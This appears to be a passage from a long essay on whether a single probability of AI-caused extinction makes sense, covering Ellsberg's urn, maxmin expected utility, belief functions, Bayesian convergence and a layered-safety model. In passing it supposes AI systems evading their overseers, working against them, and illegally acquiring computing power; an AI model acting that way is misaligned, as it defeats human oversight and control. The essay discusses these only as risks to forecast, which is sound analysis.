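Another problem with saying that every specific scenario is unlikely is that extinction covers many scenarios. If there were a hundred equally probable futures and humanity died out in twenty of them, each future would have a probability of only 1%, but extinction would have a probability of 20%. Cowen himself says that it is easier to destroy than to create, which suggests that many scenarios could end in extinction.

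Alexander's criticism of Cowen's phrase "a distant possibility" is convincing. Agnosticism doesn't imply that the danger is small, and Cowen moves from one to the other without an argument. But Alexander leaves out Cowen's best argument for going ahead with AI. Cowen imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land safely. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. He thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending, so people face radical uncertainty with or without AI, and the question is whether they get something in return.

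The strongest version of this argument is about institutions and doesn't depend on a probability of extinction. If nobody can predict what a technology will do, it makes sense to prefer institutions that have coped with surprises before, and decentralised societies have a long record of doing so. Cowen admits that the printing press contributed to religious wars and later spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, but he thinks anybody replaying history would still choose to have it. He appeals to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner can collect the knowledge scattered among millions of people. He also warns that the longer people argue about the future, the more biased they become towards pessimism, because it is easy to tell a story in which everything is destroyed, but nobody can describe in advance the thousands of adjustments by which a society adapts.

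Cowen takes the danger seriously enough to support work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and he has funded some of it. According to EconTalk's summary of a conversation with him (2023), he objects that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state to guard against a risk that is far from certain.

The starship example doesn't answer this argument, because people are building AI themselves, unlike the starship. They develop it in stages and use each version before they make the next, so firms, courts and customers have a chance to react when something goes wrong. Whether that is enough depends on whether milder failures that people can learn from will come before serious ones. The disasters in the record Cowen relies on all left survivors who could learn from them, so the record can't show that the same institutions would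 cope with a disaster that left none.

Knight says that modern society leaves production decisions to business owners on the theory that people predict the future better when they bear the results themselves. An entrepreneur who misjudges demand can lose the firm. But the owners of an AI company can lose only what they own, and if their product caused a global catastrophe, almost all the harm would fall on other people. Knight's reason for trusting entrepreneurs with uncertainty is therefore weakest for the danger Alexander has in mind.

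Cowen sounds agnostic, but he also makes forecasts of his own. He expects that the good from AI "will considerably outweigh the bad", and that waiting would mean a "more Chinese" version of the technology, since he sees no prospect of international cooperation. *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk*, on LessWrong, objects that he uses the difficulty of predicting long-run effects to dismiss technical arguments about immediate ones. An engineer who doesn't know how nuclear power will affect civilisation can still sensibly warn that a certain design of power station might melt down.

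A more careful version of Cowen's argument would focus on how much a policy changes the risk. Suppose one person thinks a five-year delay would reduce the chance of extinction from 10% to 8%, and another thinks the chance would stay at 10% because a less careful country would take the lead. They have the same P(doom) but opposite views about delay. Cowen can therefore have a reasoned position without giving a P(doom), but he needs to believe that slowing down would achieve little. That belief is also about probabilities, and it is no easier to check than the ones he objects to.

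Cowen has since turned to what AI will do to economics. New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026) reports that his new monograph predicts the decline of marginalism, the analysis of small changes in cost and benefit that has been central to economics since the 1870s. According to New Savanna, Cowen laments that the intuitions economists drew from marginalism no longer seem to work.

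Other economists have calculated with a probability of extinction. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones of Stanford University starts from what Americans are willing to pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, which implies a value of around $10 million for each life saved. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person. Removing a one-in-a-million risk would be worth $10.

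## Decisions without a single probability

Jones's calculation starts from a probability of extinction, so it can't help someone who thinks no such probability is available. Knight gave that person no rule for choosing. Savage's followers could add that anyone who chooses sensibly, even someone who agrees with Knight, behaves as if they had a probability. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in which many sensible people don't behave that way.

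### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg asks the reader to imagine an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red and the other 60 are black or yellow, in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball at random. Would you rather win $100 if it is red, or if it is black? And would you rather win $100 if it is either red or yellow, or if it is either black or yellow?

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Winning balls |
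|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 30 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 60 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 30 to 90 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 60 |

The most common answers are "red" to the first question and "black or yellow" to the second. Both times, people pick the bet for which they know the number of winning balls. But no single set of probabilities fits both answers:

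Preferring "red" to "black" requires P(red) > P(black).

Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and so P(black) > P(red).

How people value different amounts of money can't explain these answers, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing. The answers also break Savage's sure-thing principle, since the two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow.

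Ellsberg's other example has two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people he asked didn't care which colour they bet on, but preferred to draw from the first urn whichever colour it was. Knight had thought that a man who had to bet on the unknown urn would act as if the chances were equal. People remained reluctant to bet on that urn even after Ellsberg asked them to suppose that they had drawn a sample of two or four balls from it, half of them red.

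Ellsberg ran no controlled experiment and mostly reported what his colleagues said. Paul Samuelson kept to Savage's axioms, while others broke them "cheerfully, even with gusto". Savage himself was among those who broke them and stood by their choices after thinking them over. Later experiments have generally confirmed that most people choose as Ellsberg predicted when they stand to win money. In some studies, however, most people who stood to lose money preferred the unknown proportion, so people may not dislike unknown probabilities in every setting.

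Decision theorists say that a choice like this involves ambiguity, meaning that its probabilities are unknown or not unique. Ellsberg thought ambiguity depends on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of a person's information. He expected it to be high for the results of research and development or the performance of a new president. Extinction by AI is clearly ambiguous in this sense, because there is little evidence and the experts disagree.

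### Are people making a mistake?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, think the common answers to the urn problem are mistakes. They point out that someone who fills the urn and then offers you $100 if you draw black has a reason to leave out the black balls. If the offer is for red or yellow, the same person has a reason to leave out the yellow ones. A suspicious Bayesian will therefore give both common answers without being inconsistent, because the probability of black depends on which bet is offered. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people learn this caution from real bets, then misapply it to urns that nobody can rig.

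Suspicion must explain some of the choices. But many people still prefer the known proportion even when experimenters remove the reason for suspicion by letting them name the winning colour after the urn is sealed.

The two sides also share a test of rationality, which Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 2001. A choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after hearing the analysis explained. Savage's choices seem to pass. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that people should also see where such preferences lead when they make several decisions in a row.

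### Choosing with a set of probabilities

Many philosophers think that a person who can't settle on one probability should have an imprecise credence, or set of probabilities. Elga (2010) argues against this view in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, but first gives an example that seems to support it. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste, and you are asked how probable it is that the next object will be toothpaste. Nobody has statistics on such bags, and there is no symmetry to appeal to, so giving a range such as 10% to 80% seems more honest than giving 54%.

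Someone with little evidence can still have a narrow range of probabilities. Hardly anybody knows whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but 50% is clearly about right. In the toothpaste case, by contrast, the evidence doesn't support any particular number, and more intelligence or computing power wouldn't change that.

A person with a range still has to act. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that someone who meets a weakened version of Savage's conditions, plus a condition expressing dislike of ambiguity, behaves as if following a rule called maxmin expected utility:

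value of an act = its lowest expected utility under any probability in the set

The person then chooses the act with the highest value. If the set contains only one probability, this is ordinary expected utility.

If the set allows anything from 0 to 60 black balls in the urn, and dollars count as utility, the worst expected values are $33 for "red", $0 for "black", $33 for "red or yellow" and $67 for "black or yellow". The rule therefore produces both of the common answers. It also does so for somebody who believes there are between 20 and 40 black balls, since the worst expected value is then $22 for "black" and $56 for "red or yellow". The rule ranks bets by their worst expected value, not their worst prize, which is $0 for all four.

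### Going ahead or waiting

A simplified choice shows what the rule could mean for a dangerous technology. Going ahead gains 10 units of value if all goes well and loses 1,000 if there is a disaster, while waiting gives 0. If the probability of disaster is p, the expected value of going ahead is

10 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 10 − 1,010p

This is zero when p is 10/1,010, or about 1%. Now suppose someone can only narrow p down to between 0.1% and 20%. Going ahead is worth about 9 at the lower end and −192 at the upper end. Under maxmin its value is −192, so this person waits. A person who looked only at the best case would go ahead.

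Anyone with a single credence above 1% would wait too, so maxmin changes the decision only for people who might otherwise settle on a lower probability. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the superforecasters put the probability of extinction by AI between almost 0 and 1%. With that range, the expected value of going ahead is between −0.1 and nearly 10. Someone following maxmin would still wait, giving up a possible gain of nearly 10 to avoid an expected loss of 0.1. A milder rule takes a weighted average of the worst and best expected values. With the wider range of 0.1% to 20%, going ahead is better under this rule only if the worst case gets less than about 4.5% of the weight.

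So far we have assumed that waiting is perfectly safe, but in practice it might let a less careful developer take the lead. Suppose that waiting also loses 1,000 with some probability between 0 and 25%, and otherwise gives 0. Its worst expected value is then −250, which is lower than the −192 for going ahead, so someone following the rule now goes ahead. If the upper limit is 19%, the worst value of waiting is −190 and the same person waits, but at 20% it is −200 and they go ahead.

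People who can't justify a single probability may find the ends of a range just as hard to justify. Hardly anyone could defend an upper limit of 19% against one of 20%, for example, and maxmin depends entirely on one end of the range. Maxmin also gives no general support to caution about AI, because Cowen's claim that staying put isn't safe concerns the second range.

### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person must have a single probability for everything, because nobody has a good account of how to act with a range. He offers two bets on some proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

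| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 |

Elga tells you about both bets in advance, then offers them one after the other, and you learn nothing about H in between. Refusing both means giving up a guaranteed $5, so a rational person who cares only about money should take at least one. But suppose your credence in H runs from 10% to 80%. Considered alone, Bet A has an expected value of −$5 at 80%, and Bet B has an expected value of −$7.50 at 10%. Many rules for imprecise credences let you refuse each bet.

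Elga considers several ways out. One is to bet according to the midpoint, 45%. But then a ticket that pays $100 if H is true is worth exactly $45 to you, and evidence too vague to fix an exact credence seems too vague to fix an exact price. Another is that turning down Bet A narrows your credence to between 60% and 80%, so you will want Bet B. But turning down a bet should no more change your credence than putting on a rain poncho should make you more confident of rain. A third is to plan to take Bet B if you refuse Bet A. Elga objects that the money at stake in Bet B is the same whether or not you were offered Bet A, so if you care only about money, he sees no reason for you to stick to the plan.

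Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that maxmin escapes his argument. Sahlin and Weirich had defended the rule against it in *Unsharp sharpness*. Someone who follows maxmin and has taken Bet A will also take Bet B, because $5 for certain is better than Bet A alone, which has a worst expected value of −$5. If they have refused Bet A, they will refuse Bet B too and end up with nothing. A person who thinks ahead will compare these two results and take Bet A.

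The argument still counts against more permissive rules, which allow any act that is best under some probability in the set, but it doesn't show that rational people need a single probability. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can, borrows Elga's title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, and relies on the argument for more than it shows. The post uses it to dismiss the worry that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. A person who follows maxmin can answer that worry without a single probability, since the rule ranks every action.

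### Paying not to know

Along with this concession, Elga warns that maxmin can require people to pay to avoid relevant information. For example, suppose a fair coin will decide the winning colour in a draw from Ellsberg's urn, with heads for black and tails for yellow, and you win $100 if you draw that colour. Your chance of winning is half the share of black balls plus half the share of yellow ones. Black and yellow balls together make up 60 of the 90, so the chance is exactly 1/3, whatever their proportion.

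Then you see that the coin has landed heads, so you now need a black ball, which has a chance anywhere from 0 to 2/3. If the coin had landed tails, you would have needed a yellow ball, and the chance of that has the same range. Philosophers call this dilation. A precise credence becomes imprecise, and you knew in advance that it would, whatever you learned.

Suppose you can exchange the bet for $20 at any time before the draw. Under maxmin, the bet is worth $33 before you see the coin and nothing afterwards, so you would keep it if you hadn't looked and exchange it if you had. You would therefore pay up to $13 not to see the coin. For someone with a single probability, free information never makes a decision worse in expectation.

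Dilation itself is easier to defend than it looks, because your ignorance about the proportion can't affect your chance of winning before the toss but can afterwards. Paying to stay ignorant is much harder to defend, especially for a government deciding whether to fund research on a danger. You could avoid paying by deciding before the toss to keep the bet, and then sticking to that plan. But after the toss, the plan looks worse than taking the $20, and Elga's remark about mirrors applies.

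### Changing one's mind in the middle

The same urn produces preference reversals. Suppose you bet on "black or yellow". Somebody looks at the ball, tells you truthfully that it isn't yellow, and lets you switch from black to red for free. Black now has a probability of 60/90 if there are 60 black balls and 0 if there are none, so its range is 0 to 2/3 and the range for red is 1/3 to 1. Under maxmin, you switch. But someone who bets on "black or yellow" and always switches to red when the ball isn't yellow is in effect betting on "red or yellow", which you initially valued at half as much as "black or yellow".

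You could refuse to switch, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein's main example shows an odd consequence. Suppose you have a choice between red and black, and can first pay a fee to add a prize on yellow. If you then learn that the ball isn't yellow, the fee is gone and the extra prize is irrelevant. You face the same choice between red and black, with the same information, whether you paid or not. Yet someone who sticks to Ellsberg's preferences throughout must choose black if they paid and red if they didn't. Their choice depends on whether they spent money they can't get back, which economists teach their students to ignore.

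Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that the sets of probabilities in these theories aren't beliefs in the ordinary sense, since beliefs should change only in response to facts. A person can either update the set on the facts and reverse earlier plans, or keep the plans and let irrelevant history affect later choices. This is a serious problem for AI policy, where governments make decisions in stages as evidence comes in. It matters less for a single decision that nobody can revisit.

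### Soares on caution

Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Yudkowsky about the danger of AI, attacked maxmin in a series of posts on LessWrong. In *Knightian uncertainty*, he argues that it doesn't even make people cautious. You face one of two boxes, without knowing which, and have to open drawer A or drawer B:

| | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer A | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,300 (expected value $3) | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,500 (expected value $5) |
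| Drawer B | gain $2 | gain $10 |

Most people would open drawer B. Someone who applies maxmin to the dollar amounts opens drawer A, because its worst-case expected payoff is $3 and drawer B's is $2, and will almost certainly lose $1,000. The rule uses the worst box for each drawer but weights the payoffs inside that box by their odds. Soares thinks the utilities should reflect caution instead. If losing $1,000 would hurt you badly, the utility of that loss should be low enough to make drawer A a bad choice.

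This is right, but a defender of maxmin who uses the same utilities can also open drawer B. The example shows only that maxmin is no substitute for a dislike of big losses. Utilities also can't explain the common answers about Ellsberg's urn, where the only outcomes are winning $100 and winning nothing. Soares says much of people's discomfort with Bayesian betting comes from experience with con artists, which is close to Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation.

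His example of a tennis match is a stronger objection. The match is over and you have no idea whether Anabel won. If your set of probabilities includes both 0 and 1, maxmin makes you refuse a bet on either player, even at a billion to one. If you tossed a coin to choose the player, you would have an even chance of winning the bet whoever won the match, so you would accept it. But once you saw how the coin landed, you would refuse again. A defender of maxmin who says that the set is too wide needs to explain how wide it should be.

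Soares also asks why some uncertainty should go into the set while the rest gets ordinary probabilities. In the choice between going ahead and waiting, for example, the probability of disaster had a range but the loss of 1,000 was exact, and nothing in maxmin justifies the difference. He thinks this split treats part of one's uncertainty as a feature of the world instead of the mind, which Jaynes called the mind projection fallacy.

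He grants that the rule may be a useful habit for people, who are often overconfident, and he recommends playing defensively against a real opponent. An AI system working against its overseers would be such an opponent. A Bayesian would plan for whatever the system was most likely to exploit, without needing maxmin.

Richard Ngo's *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), also on LessWrong, is more accommodating. Ngo thinks many misunderstandings about AI risk arise because one side reports its beliefs directly, while the other expects claims that people can justify by a shared method. He advises people who worry about AI to make claims that others can discuss regardless of their views on Knightian uncertainty.

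### Does reason have to supply a prior?

Most of these objections hold that a person without a single probability will sometimes choose inconsistently. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, answer that rationality is a compromise between coherence and justification, much like the compromises people make when moral principles conflict. Without information, any choice of prior is arbitrary, and they think it is more rational to admit having no basis for a prior than to pretend to have one.

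This argument is stronger for AI than for the urn. A Bayesian can defend a probability of 1/3 for a black ball by saying that nothing known about the urn favours black over yellow. There is no such symmetry between extinction and survival. Someone can therefore think that Ellsberg's colleagues made a mistake about the urn and still prefer to give a range of probabilities for extinction.

Gilboa and colleagues also find Savage's axioms more convincing when the possible states of the world are given naturally than when a theorist has to construct them. The possible colours of a ball are a natural list of states. Applying Savage's method to extinction requires ranking imaginary acts, and few people would feel irrational for having no consistent ranking of them.

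In a later paper, *Rationality of belief*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2012) argue that following the Bayesian approach isn't sufficient for having rational beliefs, because people can satisfy every axiom while starting from an absurd prior. It isn't necessary either, because people often have too little information to form a prior at all.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, agree that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. The remaining dispute is over whether an arbitrary number that keeps later choices consistent is better than a range that sometimes doesn't. For a government, a range has at least one practical advantage. If it runs from 0.1% to 20% and the decision depends on whether the probability is above 1%, everyone can see that the evidence hasn't settled the matter, whereas a single figure of 5% would hide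 this. But the government still has to decide, and choosing by the worst case in the range reflects an attitude to danger that can't come from the evidence.

### Belief and plausibility

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, published another alternative to P(doom) in May 2026. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) starts with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. How confident should you be that the die will land on a star?

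You know of one star among the six faces, so your evidence supports a star to degree 1/6. Lohn calls this degree of support "belief". Two faces can't produce a star, so at most four could, and the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. If you assume that the unseen faces are like the ones you've seen, the probability is 1/3. The definitions of belief and plausibility come from a theory that the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

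Lohn proposes describing an expert's view of AI risk with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is then C, plausibility is C + I, and probability is C/(C + N).

| | C, N, I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| One expert | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
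| Another expert | 0.001, 0.003, 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Two experts could both answer 25% when asked for their P(doom), even though one has strong evidence that a catastrophe probably won't happen and the other has almost no evidence either way. Lohn suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. These questions resemble Keynes's distinction between probability and weight of evidence, and a government could put them in a questionnaire.

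The 25% in the last row depends heavily on the formula, which treats 0.4% of the relevant knowledge as representative of the other 99.6%. If each unseen face of the die is as likely to have a star as not, the probability of a star is 5/12, or 42%. Under the same assumption, the second expert's probability is almost 50%. Plausibility is weak in a different way, because an expert who knows nothing about a danger must give it a plausibility of 100%. A high figure may therefore be a reason to do research, but it is a poor reason for anything more drastic.

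The theory also has rules for combining experts' beliefs. Lohn gives an example in which two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If both leave the rest of their belief uncommitted, nothing counts against a catastrophe, and their combined belief in one is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32, or 32%. If they instead assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, their agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and their agreement on no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict between one expert's belief in catastrophe and the other's belief that there will be none. The usual method, Dempster's rule, discards the conflict and divides what remains by 0.71, which gives a belief in catastrophe of only 4.2%.

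A Bayesian gets the same 4.2% by starting at even odds and treating each expert's odds as a likelihood ratio, so both estimates count as evidence against catastrophe. But if everyone had started at 1%, experts who independently reached 15% and 20% would have found strong evidence for catastrophe, and combining that evidence would give about 81%. The combined figure therefore depends on the prior, even though the theory seemed not to need one. When the experts have read the same papers, Lohn instead recommends a kind of averaging, which gives about 17%.

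The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh had a more famous objection to Dempster's rule. Suppose one doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%, while another is 99% certain of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. They agree only on the tumour, which gets a combined weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict, so the rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999 and makes a tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

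The usual defence is that each doctor has completely ruled out the other's diagnosis, so if both are right about that, only the tumour is left. If each doctor instead assigns 1% to ignorance and 98% to the main diagnosis, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 49% each and the tumour 1.5%. That answer is sensible, but changing each doctor's opinion by one percentage point has moved the tumour from 100% to 1.5%. Another method, Yager's rule, treats conflict as ignorance and gives the tumour 0.01% in Zadeh's original case. Lohn calls the strange and varied results of these rules an important shortcoming, and values belief and plausibility mainly for making experts separate what they know from what they don't.

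## When evidence cannot settle the number or the possibilities cannot be listed

Subjective Bayesians usually answer the complaint that priors are arbitrary by saying that people may start wherever they like, because shared evidence will bring their credences together. After 10,000 cases in the insurer's warehouse records, for example, most starting points led to a fire rate of about 10%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* traces the idea that this convergence is a kind of scientific objectivity to the philosopher Charles Peirce's writing in 1877.

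### When opinions converge

Savage stated in 1954 that a Bayesian will eventually learn the truth if they start by giving it a probability above 0 and the evidence is informative about it. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result about two people who may disagree about how probable events are. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that the two must agree on which events are possible. Each can then be certain that their opinions will merge as their shared evidence grows without end.

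Suppose one person's credence in extinction starts at 10% and another's at one in a million. They receive independent pieces of evidence and agree that each piece has a likelihood ratio of 2.

| Pieces of evidence | Started at 10% | Started at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 99.999% | 51% |
| 30 | over 99.999% | 99.9% |

Their probabilities are further apart after ten pieces of evidence than at the start, but nearly equal after thirty. If the likelihood ratio is 1 instead, they stay at 10% and one in a million however much evidence they see. Even with a ratio of 2, one person's odds remain 111,111 times the other's, because Bayes' rule multiplies both by the same number, and their probabilities converge only because both approach certainty.

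The encyclopedia mentions two worries about such theorems. The theorems show only that each person must be certain of future agreement, not that people will agree, and agreement may take too long to help anybody.

People also need to agree on what the evidence means. Daron Acemoglu and two colleagues give the example of inspectors who find nuclear residue at a site, which suggests a secret weapons programme. Residue at three sites would be stronger evidence, but if the inspectors found it everywhere in the country, they would start to suspect their instruments. Their paper *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) proves that a tiny amount of doubt about what signals mean can leave two Bayesians almost certain that they will never agree. Not every small doubt has this effect, and the two may hold similar opinions for a long time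 before they diverge. They will still agree about how often the signal will appear in future. That frequency is most of what an insurer needs to know, but someone asking about extinction needs to know what the signal indicates.

### Non-canonical probabilities

The LessWrong post *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The chance of an asteroid impact is canonical even for a planet that has never had one, because routine observations of orbits bear directly on it. The post argues that for extinction by AI, the likelihood ratio stays near 1, which means the evidence barely changes anyone's initial estimate.

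The post contrasts two ways of thinking about AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building very advanced AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since without such AI everyone alive today will die anyway. Yudkowsky answered with a parable in which people welcome an approaching asteroid because they hope it will make them immortal. Someone who thinks in Yudkowsky's terms will see catastrophe as the natural outcome, while someone who thinks in Bostrom's may find it more natural that institutions adapt. According to the post, both ways of thinking fit the history of AI so far equally well, so that history gives no one a reason to change their prior.

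A Bayesian might average over many models to avoid choosing between two extremes, but the post argues that the average can still depend on the framework, which it compares to a programming language. One way to set priors without data is to halve a theory's probability for every extra bit in the shortest program that expresses it. However, a theory that is short in one language may be long in another. Suppose high-risk theories imply a 90% chance of extinction and low-risk theories imply 1%. In a language where the high-risk theories are ten bits shorter, they get about 1,000 times as much weight, and the average is about 90%. In a language where the low-risk theories are ten bits shorter, the average is about 1%.

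The arithmetic is right, but ten bits is only about two words of English. If two words can change the odds by a factor of 1,000, that is a reason to distrust both this way of setting priors and P(doom).

A reader objected in the comments that plenty of ordinary evidence bears on the question, because arguments about extinction are about how algorithms, economies and governments work, and all of these can be studied now. The author replied that astronomers agree on the mechanism of an impact, while people arguing about AI disagree about the mechanism itself. A theory that predicts doom and a theory that predicts safety can both fit everything known about algorithms and governments, so more facts of the same kind can't show which is right. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help either, because it doesn't create new evidence.

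The reader's argument seems stronger. Explaining a fact afterwards is different from having predicted it. If one theory gave a 60% chance that AI systems would evade their overseers by now, and another gave 20%, the evasion favours the first by a likelihood ratio of 3, however well the second can explain it in hindsight. The author's position is stronger in practice than in principle, because few people wrote down such probabilities in advance, and both sides can now say they expected what happened.

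The post also goes too far in claiming that priors would persist through a thousand years of safe AI. Suppose one theory implies a 2% chance of extinction every year and another 0.01%. Surviving a century is about 7.5 times as probable under the safer theory, and surviving a thousand years over 500 million times. The claim holds only for theories in which the danger starts when AI reaches a level nobody has built yet. Many people who fear extinction hold such a theory.

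### Opposite reactions to the same news

The post's most interesting argument is that the same evidence can make people disagree more. Suppose a new AI model discovers many unknown security flaws in software. One person concludes that AI is advancing faster than our ability to control it, and raises their estimate of the danger. Another expects the shock to make governments regulate AI in time, and lowers theirs.

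Under Bayes' rule, the same evidence can't move two people's credences in opposite directions if they are considering a single yes-or-no question and agree on the likelihood ratio. It can when another question is involved, such as how governments will respond. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) gives an example from politics. One person gives a probability of 3/8 to liberal policies being best on both the economy and immigration, 1/8 to conservative policies being best on both, and 1/4 to each mixture, so their credence in the liberal policy is 5/8 on each issue. They then learn only that the same side has the best policy on both issues. This rules out the mixtures and raises their credence in the liberal policy on each issue to 3/8 divided by 4/8, or 3/4. For someone with the opposite opinions, the same news lowers it from 3/8 to 1/4.

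Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, show that the opinions of ideally rational people can move apart even when they share an endless supply of evidence. In Danenberg's model, lasting divergence is possible only if some false hypothesis would produce exactly the same evidence as the true one. Otherwise, opinions converge on the truth.

Bayesian updating also limits what people can expect of their own future opinions. Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* discusses its "martingale property", which requires your present credence to equal the average of the credences you might have later, weighted by how likely you think each one is. Suppose the alarmed person is at 60%, thinks there is an 80% chance that the next model will find many flaws, and would move to 65% if it did. If it finds few, they must drop to 40%, because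 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 40% = 60%. Suppose the other person is at 2%, also gives many flaws an 80% chance, and would fall to 1.5% if the model found them. If it finds few, they must rise to 4%. Finding many flaws would therefore move the two people further apart, while finding few would bring them closer.

This makes it a good idea for people with rival theories to agree in advance, as the post suggests, on an event that would come before a catastrophe and on which way it should move their estimates. The post's example is an AI system that illegally acquires $100 million worth of computing power on its own initiative.

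The post's other argument concerns one definition of existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of humanity's potential. No finite stretch of history can show that a loss is permanent, so any computer program that sorts simulated futures into "doomed" and "not doomed" after a finite time will get some of them wrong. Definitions with a deadline, such as "extinction by 2100", avoid this problem.

Broad definitions also cause a simpler problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "existential catastrophe" for several outcomes, including extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and the permanent loss of human influence. If each of these three has a probability of 10%, the probability of at least one could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, depending on how much they overlap. If they are independent, it is about 27%, because the chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9,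 or about 73%.

### Is P(doom) unfalsifiable?

Cosmos Institute complains more bluntly that no outcome could show a P(doom) to be wrong. Its essay begins with John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. If Graunt had doubled the figure, the records would have shown the mistake. If an epidemiologist had thought in early 2020 that COVID-19 killed 10% of the people it infected instead of 1%, hospital data would soon have shown the error. But if somebody gives extinction a probability of 30% and humanity survives, they can say that they gave survival a 70% chance.

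The same is true of any probability between 0 and 1 when it applies to one case. Tomorrow's weather can't refute a 30% forecast of rain, and a single throw can't refute the claim that a die has a 1/6 chance of landing on six. Even a long series of throws can't strictly refute that claim, since a fair die could land on six in half of 10,000 throws. Popper, who made falsifiability the mark of science, proposed that scientists treat such extremely improbable results as refutations anyway. Graunt's number could be corrected because it described thousands of children, but it would have been as unfalsifiable as P(doom) if it had been the probability that one particular child would die.

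A single outcome can still be strong evidence against an extreme number. If humanity survives to 2100, that will strongly favour a 90% estimate of survival over a 0.01% estimate, because the outcome was 9,000 times more probable under the first. Survival would barely distinguish between people who put extinction at 10% and at 1%, since the likelihood ratio is only 0.99/0.9, or about 1.1. Although nobody would be left to observe it, extinction would favour the 10% estimate by ten to one.

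So the problem with a P(doom) of 10% is less that it is unfalsifiable than that no forecasting record supports it. The essay comes closer to this point when it observes that a superforecaster's record tests a general policy of forecasting, not any individual estimate.

The essay also argues that if P(doom) is a rough guide, people should stop using it to calculate expected values, and if it is a serious basis for policy, it should meet serious standards. But a rough number can be good enough for a calculation if the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. In the earlier choice between going ahead with a dangerous technology and waiting, the break-even probability was about 1%. Someone who is unsure whether the danger is 5% or 50% can use that calculation because both figures are above the break-even point, but it can't settle the choice for someone who is unsure whether the danger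 is 0.1% or 20%.

### Layers of safety and the catch-all

All of this assumes that people know which possibilities they are choosing between. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how much can depend on which possibilities are listed. He examines a model by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in which humanity has four layers of protection. Scientific barriers may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity may ban the research. If neither happens, the AI's goals may keep it from destroying humanity (alignment). Failing that, people may detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight).

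Catastrophe requires all four layers to fail. Someone with no idea how reliable the layers are might use the principle of indifference and give each a 50% chance of working if the earlier ones have failed. Grossi then varies the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Calculation | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four layers, each at 50% | 0.5⁴ | 6.25% |
| Oversight by AI is impossible without alignment | 0.5³ × 0.75 | 9.375% |
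| Oversight by means of a ban is also impossible | 0.5³ × 5/6 | 10.4% |
| One unknown extra layer at 50% | 0.5⁵ | 3.125% |
| Four unknown extra layers at 50% | 0.5⁸ | 0.39% |

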